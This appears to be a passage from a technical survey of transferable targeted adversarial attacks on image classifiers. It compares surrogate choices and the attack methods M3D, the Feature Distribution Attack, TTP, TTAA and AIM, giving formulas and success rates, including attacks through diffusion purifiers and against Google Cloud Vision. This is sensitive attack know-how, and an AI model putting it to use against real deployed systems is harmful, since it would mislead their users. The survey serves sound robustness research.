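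Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, compared one surrogate with two. With a single fixed ResNet-50, their targeted attack succeeded on 77.6% of images, averaged over four victim models. With two ResNet-50s that kept training during the attack, it succeeded on 80.4%. They credit the ensemble for the gain, but the comparison also changed whether the surrogates were trained during the attack, and a second network of the same design adds little.

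Every surrogate in the ensemble needs an output for the target class and adds a forward and a backward pass to each iteration.

### Architecture

Models with architectures closely related to the victim's usually make good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong untargeted transfer from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-201, from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and from a tiny vision transformer to a bigger one. It also reports that EfficientNet surrogates work well against MobileNetV3, which uses parts of the EfficientNet design.

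An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't deliberately choose a surrogate with a related one, but some surrogates work well against many architectures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested the same untargeted attack, OPS, on two surrogates with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Examples made with ResNet-50 fooled a standard vision transformer 65.0% of the time and Swin 67.2%. Examples made with ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers, fooled them 92.8% and 96.6% of the time.

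A shared architecture does not guarantee transfer either. In the same study, perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled that network every time, but they fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. At each step of training, the defender perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss and then updates the network to classify them correctly anyway:

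$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the size of perturbation the network should withstand. An ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that predict the label, even if a tiny change to the pixels would reverse them. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network has to rely more on large structures such as outlines and body parts.

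In 2021, Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon trained surrogates to be "slightly robust", meaning that they withstood only very small perturbations, and reported that this substantially improved targeted transfer, even from convolutional networks to transformers. A plausible reason is that mild robustness training stops the surrogate from relying on the most fragile patterns, which other networks are least likely to share. It may also leave the surrogate easy enough to fool that the attack can still produce strong evidence for the target class.

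Two later studies seem to disagree about how much a surrogate's robustness matters. *Defense That Attacks* concludes that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) finds that the robustness of a defended surrogate makes little difference. Both tested only untargeted attacks.

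| | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) and ImageNet |
| Attacks | One | Nine |
| Attack budget | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |
| Defended surrogates | Four architectures, trained to withstand 2/255 | Public models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defences at the same budgets as the attacks |
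| Comparison | Each architecture with and without adversarial training | Undefended models with the least, median and most robust defended ones, plus ten defended CIFAR-10 models of graded robustness |

*Defense That Attacks* measures the victims' accuracy on adversarial examples, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. Against ordinary victims, accuracy was 32.9% with ordinary surrogates and 26.6% with adversarially trained ones. Against adversarially trained victims, the figures were 48.1% and 13.2%. (The adversarially trained convolutional networks classify 57% to 69% of clean images correctly, so ordinary surrogates had a fairly small effect on them.)

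To explain the difference in transfer, *Defense That Attacks* presents maps of the pixels that contributed most to each network's output. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, whereas the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the account above, but a few images can't establish that the difference in features causes the difference in transfer.

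Fenaux and colleagues based their conclusion about robustness on a comparison of only defended models. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack, then used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred was between -0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance or to a real effect that the test was too small to confirm. Because all ten were already defended, the test also can't show whether adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate than an undefended one.

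The studies therefore do not conflict on that question. They also agree that a defended surrogate works better against defended victims. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the defended victims' error rate by 2.5 percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks, while attacks from the median defended surrogate raised it by 9.0.

The results do conflict when the victim is undefended. *Defense That Attacks* finds that adversarially trained surrogates work better against these victims too, whereas Fenaux and colleagues find that they work much worse. On ImageNet, undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended victims by 33.2 points, while the median defended surrogate raised it by only 8.2.

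The most likely reason is the size of the attack's perturbation relative to those the surrogate was trained to withstand. *Defense That Attacks* allows perturbations eight times as large as those its surrogates were trained on. Fenaux and colleagues use the budget at which RobustBench ranks its defences, so the perturbation often fails to fool the surrogate itself, which leaves little to transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, a plain iterative attack at 4/255 fooled its own adversarially trained surrogate on 14% to 42% of images, depending on the architecture, and at 16/255 it did so on 63% to 95%. At 16/255, examples made with an adversarially trained Swin also fooled ordinary classifiers on 78.5% of images on average, compared with 6.2% for examples made with an ordinary ResNet-50. These two surrogates also differ in architecture, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

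Results for LGV, one of the attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, also suggest that too much robustness is the problem. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking. On CIFAR-10, using the median defended surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of undefended victims to 91.9%, while most other attacks using that surrogate left it below 30%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training, which doesn't use adversarial examples, reduces the surrogate's robustness.

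An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim is defended must therefore choose which kind of victim to favor. With VNI-FGSM, one of the better attacks in the study, switching to a defended ImageNet surrogate raised the error rate of defended victims from 30.0% to 36.4% but lowered that of undefended victims from 58.2% to 34.8%. A large perturbation budget and mild adversarial training seem to avoid most of this trade-off, so the slightly robust surrogate is the safer choice at 16/255. However, none of these figures measures whether the victim returns a chosen class, and the 2021 work is still the more direct evidence on that.

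### Transfer between defended models

*Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that defences built for the same purpose share weaknesses, so an attacker who breaks a public one can also break similar private ones. The paper compares two classifiers by mapping the sign of each one's gradient at every pixel value of an image, with negligible gradients set to zero, and computing the cosine similarity between the two maps. The similarity was near zero for two ordinary classifiers and for an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, but consistently positive for two adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures.

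Transfer between the four adversarially trained classifiers was still rare at 4/255. A plain iterative attack fooled the other three on 5.8% of images on average, and OPS, which is designed to transfer, fooled them on 5.9%. These victims also withstand direct attack fairly well. The plain attack's transfer rates were 10% to 32% of its success rate when the attacker has the victim's own parameters. *Shared Vulnerabilities* takes the similar results of the two attacks as a sign that the shared weakness, rather than attack design, produces the transfer. At 16/255, though, OPS fooled the other classifiers on 48.5% of images and the plain attack on 37.2%, so attack design still matters at the budget that most targeted work uses.

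The results for purifiers were much worse for the defender, and they include targeted attacks. A purifier is meant to remove any perturbation from an image before the classifier receives it. Some blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to add noise and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities* optimises the perturbation through a small diffusion purifier that serves as a surrogate for the victim's. It averages the gradient over five random runs because the added noise varies.

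At 16/255, the attack reached the target class on an average of 80.9% of images across the eight purifiers tested, with a range of 62.0% to 96.6%. An attack computed on the classifier alone averaged 2.4%. However, the attacker had the exact ResNet-50 classifier used behind every purifier, so only the purifier was unknown. *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. In untargeted tests at 4/255, examples optimised through a simple blurring filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, on 7.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for examples optimised through the diffusion surrogate. This shows that the surrogate purifier should remove about as much as the victim's does, but not how well the attack would work if the classifier were also unknown.

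The attack takes 2.3 minutes per image, compared with about three seconds for the undefended case described earlier. Like the basic iterative attack, it needs no new training for each target class.

### The model-discrepancy bound

A surrogate's value depends on how often it agrees with the victim about adversarial examples, and Zhao, Chu and colleagues used this to derive an upper bound on how often the attack fails. They assume that the surrogate and the victim both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task. Let $E(f,y_t)$ be the share of adversarial examples that $f$ does not assign to the target class, and $E(f,f')$ the share on which $f$ and $f'$ disagree.

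The victim can miss the target class on an example only if the surrogate misses it too or the two networks disagree. Therefore:

$$E(f_v,y_t)\le E(f_s,y_t)+E(f_s,f_v)$$

The attacker can't measure the last term, because it involves the victim. But it can't be larger than the greatest disagreement between any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Replacing it with that maximum, and measuring both terms on a finite sample of adversarial examples, gives the bound:

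$$E(f_v,y_t)\le\hat{E}(f_s,y_t)+\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\hat{E}(h,h')+\Omega$$

Hats mark averages over the sample, $\sup$ is the maximum over all pairs $h,h'$, and $\Omega$ corrects for using a sample instead of the whole distribution. Zhao, Chu and colleagues treat this correction as minor. If the surrogate misses the target class on 5% of the examples and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 10%, the victim misses it on at most 15%, plus $\Omega$.

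Ordinary attacks lower only the first term. The second term also depends on the adversarial examples, so an attacker can lower it by looking for examples to which all good classifiers assign the same label. The right-hand side does not include the victim's parameters.

### Training surrogates to disagree

The method that Zhao, Chu and colleagues derived from the bound, called M3D, uses two surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$, to search for the greatest disagreement. Both have the same architecture and start with ImageNet training. A generator $G$, which outputs the adversarial example $z=G(x)$, learns alongside them. Training uses three losses:

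$$L_a=\ell\bigl(D_1(z),y_t\bigr)+\ell\bigl(D_2(z),y_t\bigr)$$

$$L_d=\lVert D_1(z)-D_2(z)\rVert_1$$

$$L_c=\ell\bigl(D_1(x),y\bigr)+\ell\bigl(D_2(x),y\bigr)$$

The attack loss $L_a$ is low when both surrogates assign the adversarial example to the target class. The discrepancy $L_d$ adds up the differences between their outputs, and the classification loss $L_c$ is low when both still label the clean image correctly. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

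1. The generator produces adversarial examples within the budget, and both surrogates classify them.
2. With the surrogates fixed, the generator's parameters move to lower $L_a+L_d$, so that both surrogates return the target class and agree with each other.
3. With the generator fixed, the surrogates' parameters move to lower $L_c-L_d$, so that they disagree as much as possible about the adversarial examples while classifying clean images correctly.

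Without $L_c$ in the last step, the surrogates could disagree just by classifying badly. A perturbation that relies on a detail of one decision boundary stops working once the surrogates' boundaries move apart, so the generator has to push images well inside the target class.

Most of the gain comes from the disagreement between the surrogates. Two trainable ResNet-50 surrogates averaged the 80.4% mentioned above without the discrepancy loss and 93.6% with it. Against a ResNet-50 that relies less on texture because it was trained on stylised pictures, success rose from 31.5% to 65.4%.

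The next table compares M3D with TTP, the strongest earlier generator-based attack in the study, at 16/255. Each cell lists TTP's targeted success rate in percent, then M3D's.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | – | 45.8 / 79.5 | 45.9 / 81.9 | 27.2 / 68.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9 / 92.7 | – | 68.7 / 94.2 | 57.1 / 90.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 / 92.4 | 81.6 / 94.4 | – | 80.6 / 93.9 |

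Under TTP, ResNet-50 is a much better surrogate for VGG-19 than DenseNet-121 is, although neither belongs to the VGG family. With M3D the two work equally well, so training the surrogates to disagree can make up for starting with a weaker one. VGG-19 gains the most from M3D but is still the worst surrogate.

TTP and M3D made the victims misclassify images about equally often, but M3D was better at the second half of the dual objective, reaching the target class. Zhao, Chu and colleagues scaled up the perturbations and gave them to VGG-19 without the underlying photographs. VGG-19 assigned 45.6% of the perturbations made by M3D on ResNet-50 to the target class, compared with 25.0% for TTP. Against Google Cloud Vision, M3D succeeded on an average of 38% of images across five target classes, and TTP on 12%. This test used the loose criterion described earlier and also accepted "dog" when the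 target was "bulldog".

M3D largely fails against adversarially trained victims when its surrogates start as ordinary networks. All the victims in the following table are ResNet-50s, as are the surrogates.

| Victim's training | TTP, budget 16 | M3D, budget 16 | M3D, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix (mixes of distorted copies of each image) | 73.1 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Adversarial, up to 0.5 per pixel value | 4.6 | 7.8 | 65.2 |
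| Adversarial, up to 1 per pixel value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |

On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, adversarially training a victim model against changes of 1 is enough to block almost every targeted attack that may change pixel values by up to 16. Average success rates against ordinary victims are a very poor guide to success against an adversarially trained one.

The last row also shows how little the bound guarantees. M3D reached the target class on 98.3% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 0.9% against this adversarially trained one. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes both networks, the greatest disagreement is at least 97%, so the bound allows the attack to fail almost every time. M3D's estimate of the maximum would miss such a gap because it uses just two networks of one architecture. The bound is better understood as the motivation for a training method that works well in practice against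 ordinary victims.

The method needs more data than an iterative attack. Zhao, Chu and colleagues trained on 49,950 ImageNet images from the victim's training set, and $L_c$ requires the correct label for each. Because the surrogates learn to disagree about the examples for one target class, a new target class requires retraining both the surrogates and the generator.

### Surrogates trained with few or no labels

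An attacker without a large labelled dataset can train the surrogate on a task other than classification. In 2020, Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and Hao Chen trained surrogates, which they called substitute models, on only tens of images from the victim's domain. A classifier would memorise so few images, so they trained their networks to reconstruct pictures instead, for example by restoring a rotated image or one cut into shuffled jigsaw pieces. In another version, the network had to turn any image of a class into a fixed example of that class, the prototype. Reconstruction provides a correct value for every pixel, so the network learns far more from each image than it would from a single label. Restoring rotated or shuffled images needs no labels, but the prototype version requires knowing which images belong together.

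Li and colleagues exclude this method from their comparison because even a few images give the attacker information about the victim's domain. For their own attack, CDTA, they train the ImageNet surrogate without labels, reasoning that such a network can't overfit to one set of classes.

The training method is a form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Each image yields two versions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, through random cropping, flipping and blurring. A feature extractor $h$ turns each version into a vector, and a small additional network $p$ tries to predict one vector from the other. Training maximises:

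$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(p(h(x_1)),\,h(x_2)\bigr)+\cos\bigl(p(h(x_2)),\,h(x_1)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In each term, training treats the second vector as a constant, which helps prevent the extractor from giving every image the same vector. Li and colleagues adapted this scheme from an existing method, SimSiam, and call their version contrastive spectral training. They dropped the alterations that strongly affect colour, such as conversion to grey. They also added a layer that converts the image to frequencies, removes the high ones and converts it back, so that the extractor learns from shapes and broad structure without the fine detail. They remove this layer after training.

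The attack then pushes the image's features away from their original values, at three internal layers and at the output:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}-\cos\bigl(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

Here $h_l$ denotes the features at layer $l$. Li and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 16 to test the effect of the surrogate's training. The table shows the percentage of images that the victims misclassified, averaged over four victims per dataset.

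| Victim's dataset | Supervised surrogate | SimSiam | Contrastive spectral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 67 | 26 | 84 |
| Flowers | 11 | 7 | 28 |
| Birds | 65 | 18 | 82 |
| Food | 79 | 41 | 94 |

Training without labels made a worse surrogate than ordinary supervised training until Li and colleagues changed the alterations and removed the high frequencies, so the lack of labels can't be what makes the surrogate good. They attribute the improvement to a better balance between shape and texture, which would fit the findings on adversarially trained surrogates. But the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, and it doesn't include a supervised surrogate trained with the frequency filter, which might do as well or better.

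The formula only moves the image away from its original features, and a feature extractor has no class outputs to target. A targeted version would have to move the features towards those of a picture of the target class, so it would need at least one such picture. Li and colleagues did not test a targeted version.

### When the victim descends from a public model

Many organisations fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on their own data rather than train a model from scratch. An attacker can download the same public model and use it as the surrogate, without any of the organisation's data.

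*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for speech recognition with four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and recordings in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacks were untargeted, meant to cause transcription errors rather than produce a chosen sentence. The paper measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, and can exceed 100%. Perturbations had to keep the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 27 decibels, so the figures are not comparable with those for images.

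Perturbations made on the original public model raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues report that the models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Their defence trains the victim on perturbations from the public model and on others that combine the gradients of the public model and the victim. It lowered the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%.

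They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and applies the same training procedure to the public model, but with different data from the defender's. For Polish and Portuguese and three of the public models, the defended victims averaged a word error rate of 16% on clean speech. Attacks made with the public model raised it to 24%, and attacks made with the attacker's surrogate raised it to 43%. Knowing the public model and the training procedure made up for much of the attacker's lack of the defender's data.

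## Training a separate network for each target class

M3D trains two surrogates and a generator for every target class. Other attacks leave the surrogate unchanged and train additional networks. For the Feature Distribution Attack, the attacker trains classifiers that recognise the target class from the surrogate's internal features, but still optimises each image separately. TTP, TTAA and AIM instead train a generator for each target class. These last four attacks all need photographs of the target class.

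### The Feature Distribution Attack

As noted earlier, a perturbation computed from the surrogate's final output mostly affects the surrogate's own last layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, therefore attack an intermediate layer $l$, whose features for an image $x$ are $h_l(x)$. They train a binary classifier $g_{l,t}$ that takes these features and outputs the probability that the image belongs to class $t$. Training uses the whole ImageNet training set, with the target class as the positive examples. The attack then solves:

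$$\max_{\delta}\ g_{l,t}\bigl(h_l(x+\delta)\bigr)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The first term rewards features that resemble those of the target class. The second, the displacement term that CDTA later reused, moves the features away from their original values. The attacker runs ten iterations with momentum, as in the basic loop.

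Inkawhich and colleagues set $\eta$ to one millionth, yet the displacement term raises success considerably. A likely reason is that they implement the first term as a cross-entropy loss. Once the gradient of that loss has almost vanished, even a tiny displacement term can determine the direction of the step.

They also tried replacing the displacement term with one that lowers the probability of the source image's class, which requires a trained classifier for that class too. The table gives targeted success in percent at a budget of 16. Each image has a target chosen at random from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

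| Surrogate → victim | Output-layer attack | Target probability only | With source-class term | With displacement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 18.1 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 15.9 |

The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of layer. To find the best one, Inkawhich and colleagues trained 380 classifiers, one for each of ten classes at each of 38 layers spread across three surrogates. Perturbations made at early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the target class, while those made near the output were too specific to the surrogate. The best layers were in between, just before the classifiers' predictions began to agree closely with the surrogate's own output. At its best layer, DenseNet-121 gave an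 average success rate of 34%, ResNet-50 gave 18% and VGG-19 only 2.3%. The best layer for a surrogate was the same for every victim tested, so an attacker can find it by testing on another model of their own instead of the victim.

The classifiers are shallow but can be large. In this first version, each has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes the whole feature map as input. At the best ResNet-50 layer, the feature map has 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 values, so the first hidden layer alone needs about 40 million weights, more than all of ResNet-50. The same group's *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* uses a convolutional design instead, which needs about 1.3 million weights at the same layer. It also averages the objective over several layers. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, using five layers instead of one raised the success rate from 19.4% to the 38.6% mentioned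 earlier.

Training one of the newer classifiers takes 8,000 batches of 64 images, or 512,000 image presentations. Half of these show the target class, so each of its roughly 1,300 photographs appears about 200 times. To be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through five layers, an attacker needs 5,000 such classifiers for each surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues say that each one takes very little computation to train and that an attacker can train them in parallel. Li and colleagues left the target-class term out of CDTA because it requires heavy computation and labels. Inkawhich and colleagues kept the term in their 2021 work, which aimed at proxy classes.

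### TTP: matching photographs of the target class

GAP (2018) and CDA (2019) train a generator to perturb images so that the surrogate returns the target label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that this fits the generator to the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from one network to another. Their method, TTP (transferable targeted perturbation), instead trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs on perturbed images match its outputs on real photographs of the target class.

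Each training step runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a batch of source images $x_i$ and an equally large batch of target-class photographs $x_i^t$.
2. Random rotation, cropping, flipping, colour changes or conversion to grey produce an augmented copy $\tilde{x}_i$ of each source image.
3. The generator processes the source images and their copies, and outputs a new image for each, with no limit yet on the changes.
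4. A small Gaussian filter smooths these outputs. Clipping then brings every pixel value to within the perturbation budget of the generator's input, giving $x'_i$ and $\tilde{x}'_i$.
5. The surrogate, whose parameters stay fixed, processes the perturbed images, the perturbed copies and the target-class photographs.
6. Three losses compare the surrogate's outputs, and their gradient updates the generator.

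The first loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so Naseer and colleagues add both orders. With $\pi(x)$ for the softmax of the surrogate's outputs and $N$ for the batch size:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(x'_i)\,\Vert\,\pi(x^t_i)\bigr)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(x^t_i)\,\Vert\,\pi(x'_i)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(a\,\Vert\,b)=\sum_j a_j\log\frac{a_j}{b_j}$$

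A simplified example with three classes shows how this differs from cross-entropy. Suppose the surrogate gives a goose photograph probabilities of 0.90 for goose, 0.08 for black swan and 0.02 for fire truck, and gives a perturbed image 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Cross-entropy with the label "goose" is 0.105 for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them. The symmetric KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.25, and it falls to zero only when the probabilities for swan and fire truck match as well. The generator therefore has to produce images that the surrogate responds to as it does to geese in general, including which other classes they resemble.

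The second loss, $L^{aug}$, applies the same formula to the perturbed copies. It favours target-class patterns that survive rotation, cropping and changes of colour.

The third loss matches neighbourhoods, meaning how similar the images in a batch are to one another. It starts from two tables of cosine similarities between surrogate outputs:

$$S^s_{ij}=\cos\bigl(f_s(x'_i),\,f_s(\tilde{x}'_j)\bigr),\qquad S^t_{ij}=\cos\bigl(f_s(x^t_i),\,f_s(x^t_j)\bigr)$$

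A softmax turns each row into probabilities, written $\bar{S}$, and the loss is again a symmetric KL divergence:

$$L^{sim}=\sum_{i,j}\bar{S}^t_{ij}\log\frac{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}{\bar{S}^s_{ij}}+\sum_{i,j}\bar{S}^s_{ij}\log\frac{\bar{S}^s_{ij}}{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}$$

If the target class is goose, perturbed images of a teapot and a school bus should be about as similar to each other, as measured by the surrogate, as two photographs of geese. Training minimises the sum $L+L^{aug}+L^{sim}$.

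None of these losses uses class labels, so the surrogate need not be a classifier, although someone still has to choose the target-class photographs. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on the features of MoCo, a network trained without labels, and report better targeted transfer than GAP and CDA achieved with surrogates trained with labels. Replacing the ImageNet source images with paintings made little difference to most results.

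In their main test, Naseer and colleagues used the ten target classes that Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen for the Feature Distribution Attack, including goose, cannon and fire truck. They perturbed 49,950 ImageNet validation images towards each class at a budget of 16. The table shows targeted success rates (%) against WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers. DIM is an iterative attack that uses momentum and randomly transformed inputs, and Po+Trip is the iterative attack whose loss did worse than cross-entropy in longer runs.

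| Surrogate | DIM | Po+Trip | GAP | CDA | TTP | TTP, four surrogates of the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 32.6 | 48.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 92.6 |

TTP's best-known result is the 32.63% it reached with a VGG-19 surrogate, almost four times CDA's rate and 16 times Po+Trip's. This was a large advance in 2021, although M3D has since outperformed TTP. The lead over CDA is much smaller with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The comparison leaves out the stronger iterative attacks, which use the logit loss, so the factor of 16 doesn't measure TTP's lead over them.

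TTP also did better than the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack on the same ten target classes and at the same budget. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP succeeded on 84.4% of images, compared with 48.3% for the Feature Distribution Attack. From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, TTP succeeded on 48.3% and the Feature Distribution Attack on 6.0%.

TTP's first KL loss alone more than doubled success compared with GAP and CDA in a test against a VGG-16 trained on stylised pictures. Augmentation added another large gain, but the gain varied widely between target classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ordinary VGG-16 as the model attacked, augmentation raised average success from 63.5% to 78.8%. Success for hippopotamus rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while success for great grey owl rose only from 56.5% to 56.7%.

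The gain from using several surrogates fits the earlier argument for ensembles. Naseer and colleagues examined the outputs, before clipping, of generators trained to target "snowmobile". The generator trained on DenseNet-121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, while the one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. Training on both surrogates would favour outputs that include both features.

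TTP's success varied widely among the ten target classes. Against the stylised VGG-16, it succeeded on 69.6% of images when the target was goose but 1.3% when it was great grey owl. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators for 100 classes, one drawn from each of 100 groups. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success was 77.5% on DenseNet-121 and 69.6% on VGG-19, compared with 81.6% and 78.2% for the original ten. The original ten classes seem somewhat easier than average, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

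### TTAA: a discriminator that learns during the attack

Wang, Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches in TTAA (transferable targeted adversarial attack). They keep TTP's symmetric KL loss on the surrogate's outputs and call the fixed surrogate the label discriminator. They add a feature discriminator $D$, a network of four convolutional layers. It takes features from an intermediate layer of the surrogate and outputs the probability that those features come from a real photograph of the target class.

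This resembles the classifier in the Feature Distribution Attack, but $D$ learns alongside the generator. The generator minimises $L_G$ while the feature discriminator minimises $L_D$:

$$L_G=L-\sum_i\log D\bigl(h_l(x'_i)\bigr)$$

$$L_D=-\sum_i\log\bigl(1-D(h_l(x'_i))\bigr)-\sum_i\log D\bigl(h_l(x^t_i)\bigr)$$

The paper's expanded formula for $L_D$ swaps the real and perturbed images, but the algorithm printed beside it has them in the correct places. A fixed classifier may have weaknesses that a perturbation can exploit without closely resembling the target class. But here, whenever the generator finds such a weakness, the next update of $D$ counteracts it.

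Wang, Yang and colleagues also noticed that a generator may concentrate the useful part of its perturbation in one region of the image. During training, they therefore set randomly chosen squares of the perturbation to zero, so that the rest had to be effective without them. In their tests, the output loss alone gave the lowest transfer, adding the feature discriminator raised it significantly, and random dropping raised it further. The everywhere attack later served the same purpose for iterative methods.

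The next table gives the targeted success rate (%) for three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog) at a budget of 16. ODI is the iterative attack mentioned earlier that renders the image onto three-dimensional objects. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate once to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, then attacks iteratively.

| Surrogate → victim | TTP | ODI | DRA | TTAA |
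|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 41.2 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 64.5 | 37.4 | 75.1 | 70.1 |
| VGG-19 → SqueezeNet | 14.2 | 14.9 | 75.0 | 31.7 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasise TTAA's 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, where its margin over TTP is by far the largest in the table. DRA's 87.7% is the more demanding comparison, because DRA trains nothing for a particular class and still beats TTAA in the last two rows. TTAA trains for 60 epochs (complete passes through the source images), while Naseer and colleagues used 20 for TTP. If the TTP generators in this comparison had only 20, some of TTAA's gain over TTP may come from longer training.

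TTAA's averages also cover only three target classes. Naseer and colleagues' results for individual classes differ by tens of percentage points, so a different choice of classes could change TTAA's averages noticeably. For the same reason, TTAA's averages can't be compared with M3D's, which cover ten classes.

### AIM: a guiding image as a second input

TTP and TTAA use target-class photographs only in training. In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) also give the generator a target-class photograph whenever it perturbs an image. They choose this guiding image at random from the target class and use different guiding images for training and testing.

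The guiding image enters at several points inside the generator. At each point, AIM resizes it to match the generator's current feature map $F$. Two convolutions then turn the resized picture into a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$, which change the feature map to:

$$F'=(1+\alpha)\,F+\beta$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, the generator works as it would without a guiding image. Otherwise, the guiding image can strengthen or weaken features at particular places in the source image.

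Training uses two losses, where $x_g$ is the guiding image, $z(\cdot)$ the surrogate's logits and $h(\cdot)$ its features at an intermediate layer:

$$L_{logit}=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(x')-z(x_g)\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\max\bigl(0,\ m-\lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert\bigr)^2$$

$$L_{feat}=\cos\bigl(h(x'),h(x)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(h(x'),h(x_g)\bigr)$$

Both reward similarity to the guiding image and distance from the source image. However, the second half of $L_{logit}$ probably has very little effect at the default margin of $m = 0.2$, because the term is zero beyond the margin and the logit vectors of two images from different classes are usually much more than 0.2 apart.

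The feature loss matters more than the logit loss. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, targeted success averaged over ten victims was 16.5% with the logit loss alone, 42.1% with the feature loss alone and 61.5% with both. TTP reached 42.6% in the same comparison. These averages include the surrogate itself, on which both attacks succeed almost every time.

The comparison is cleaner on the three transformers among the victims. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TTP averaged 5.8% on them and AIM averaged 21.0%. With DenseNet-169, TTP averaged 5.9% and AIM 24.4%. It's unclear whether AIM or TTAA is stronger, because AIM uses the same three target classes and budget as TTAA but different surrogates, and its comparison does not include TTAA.

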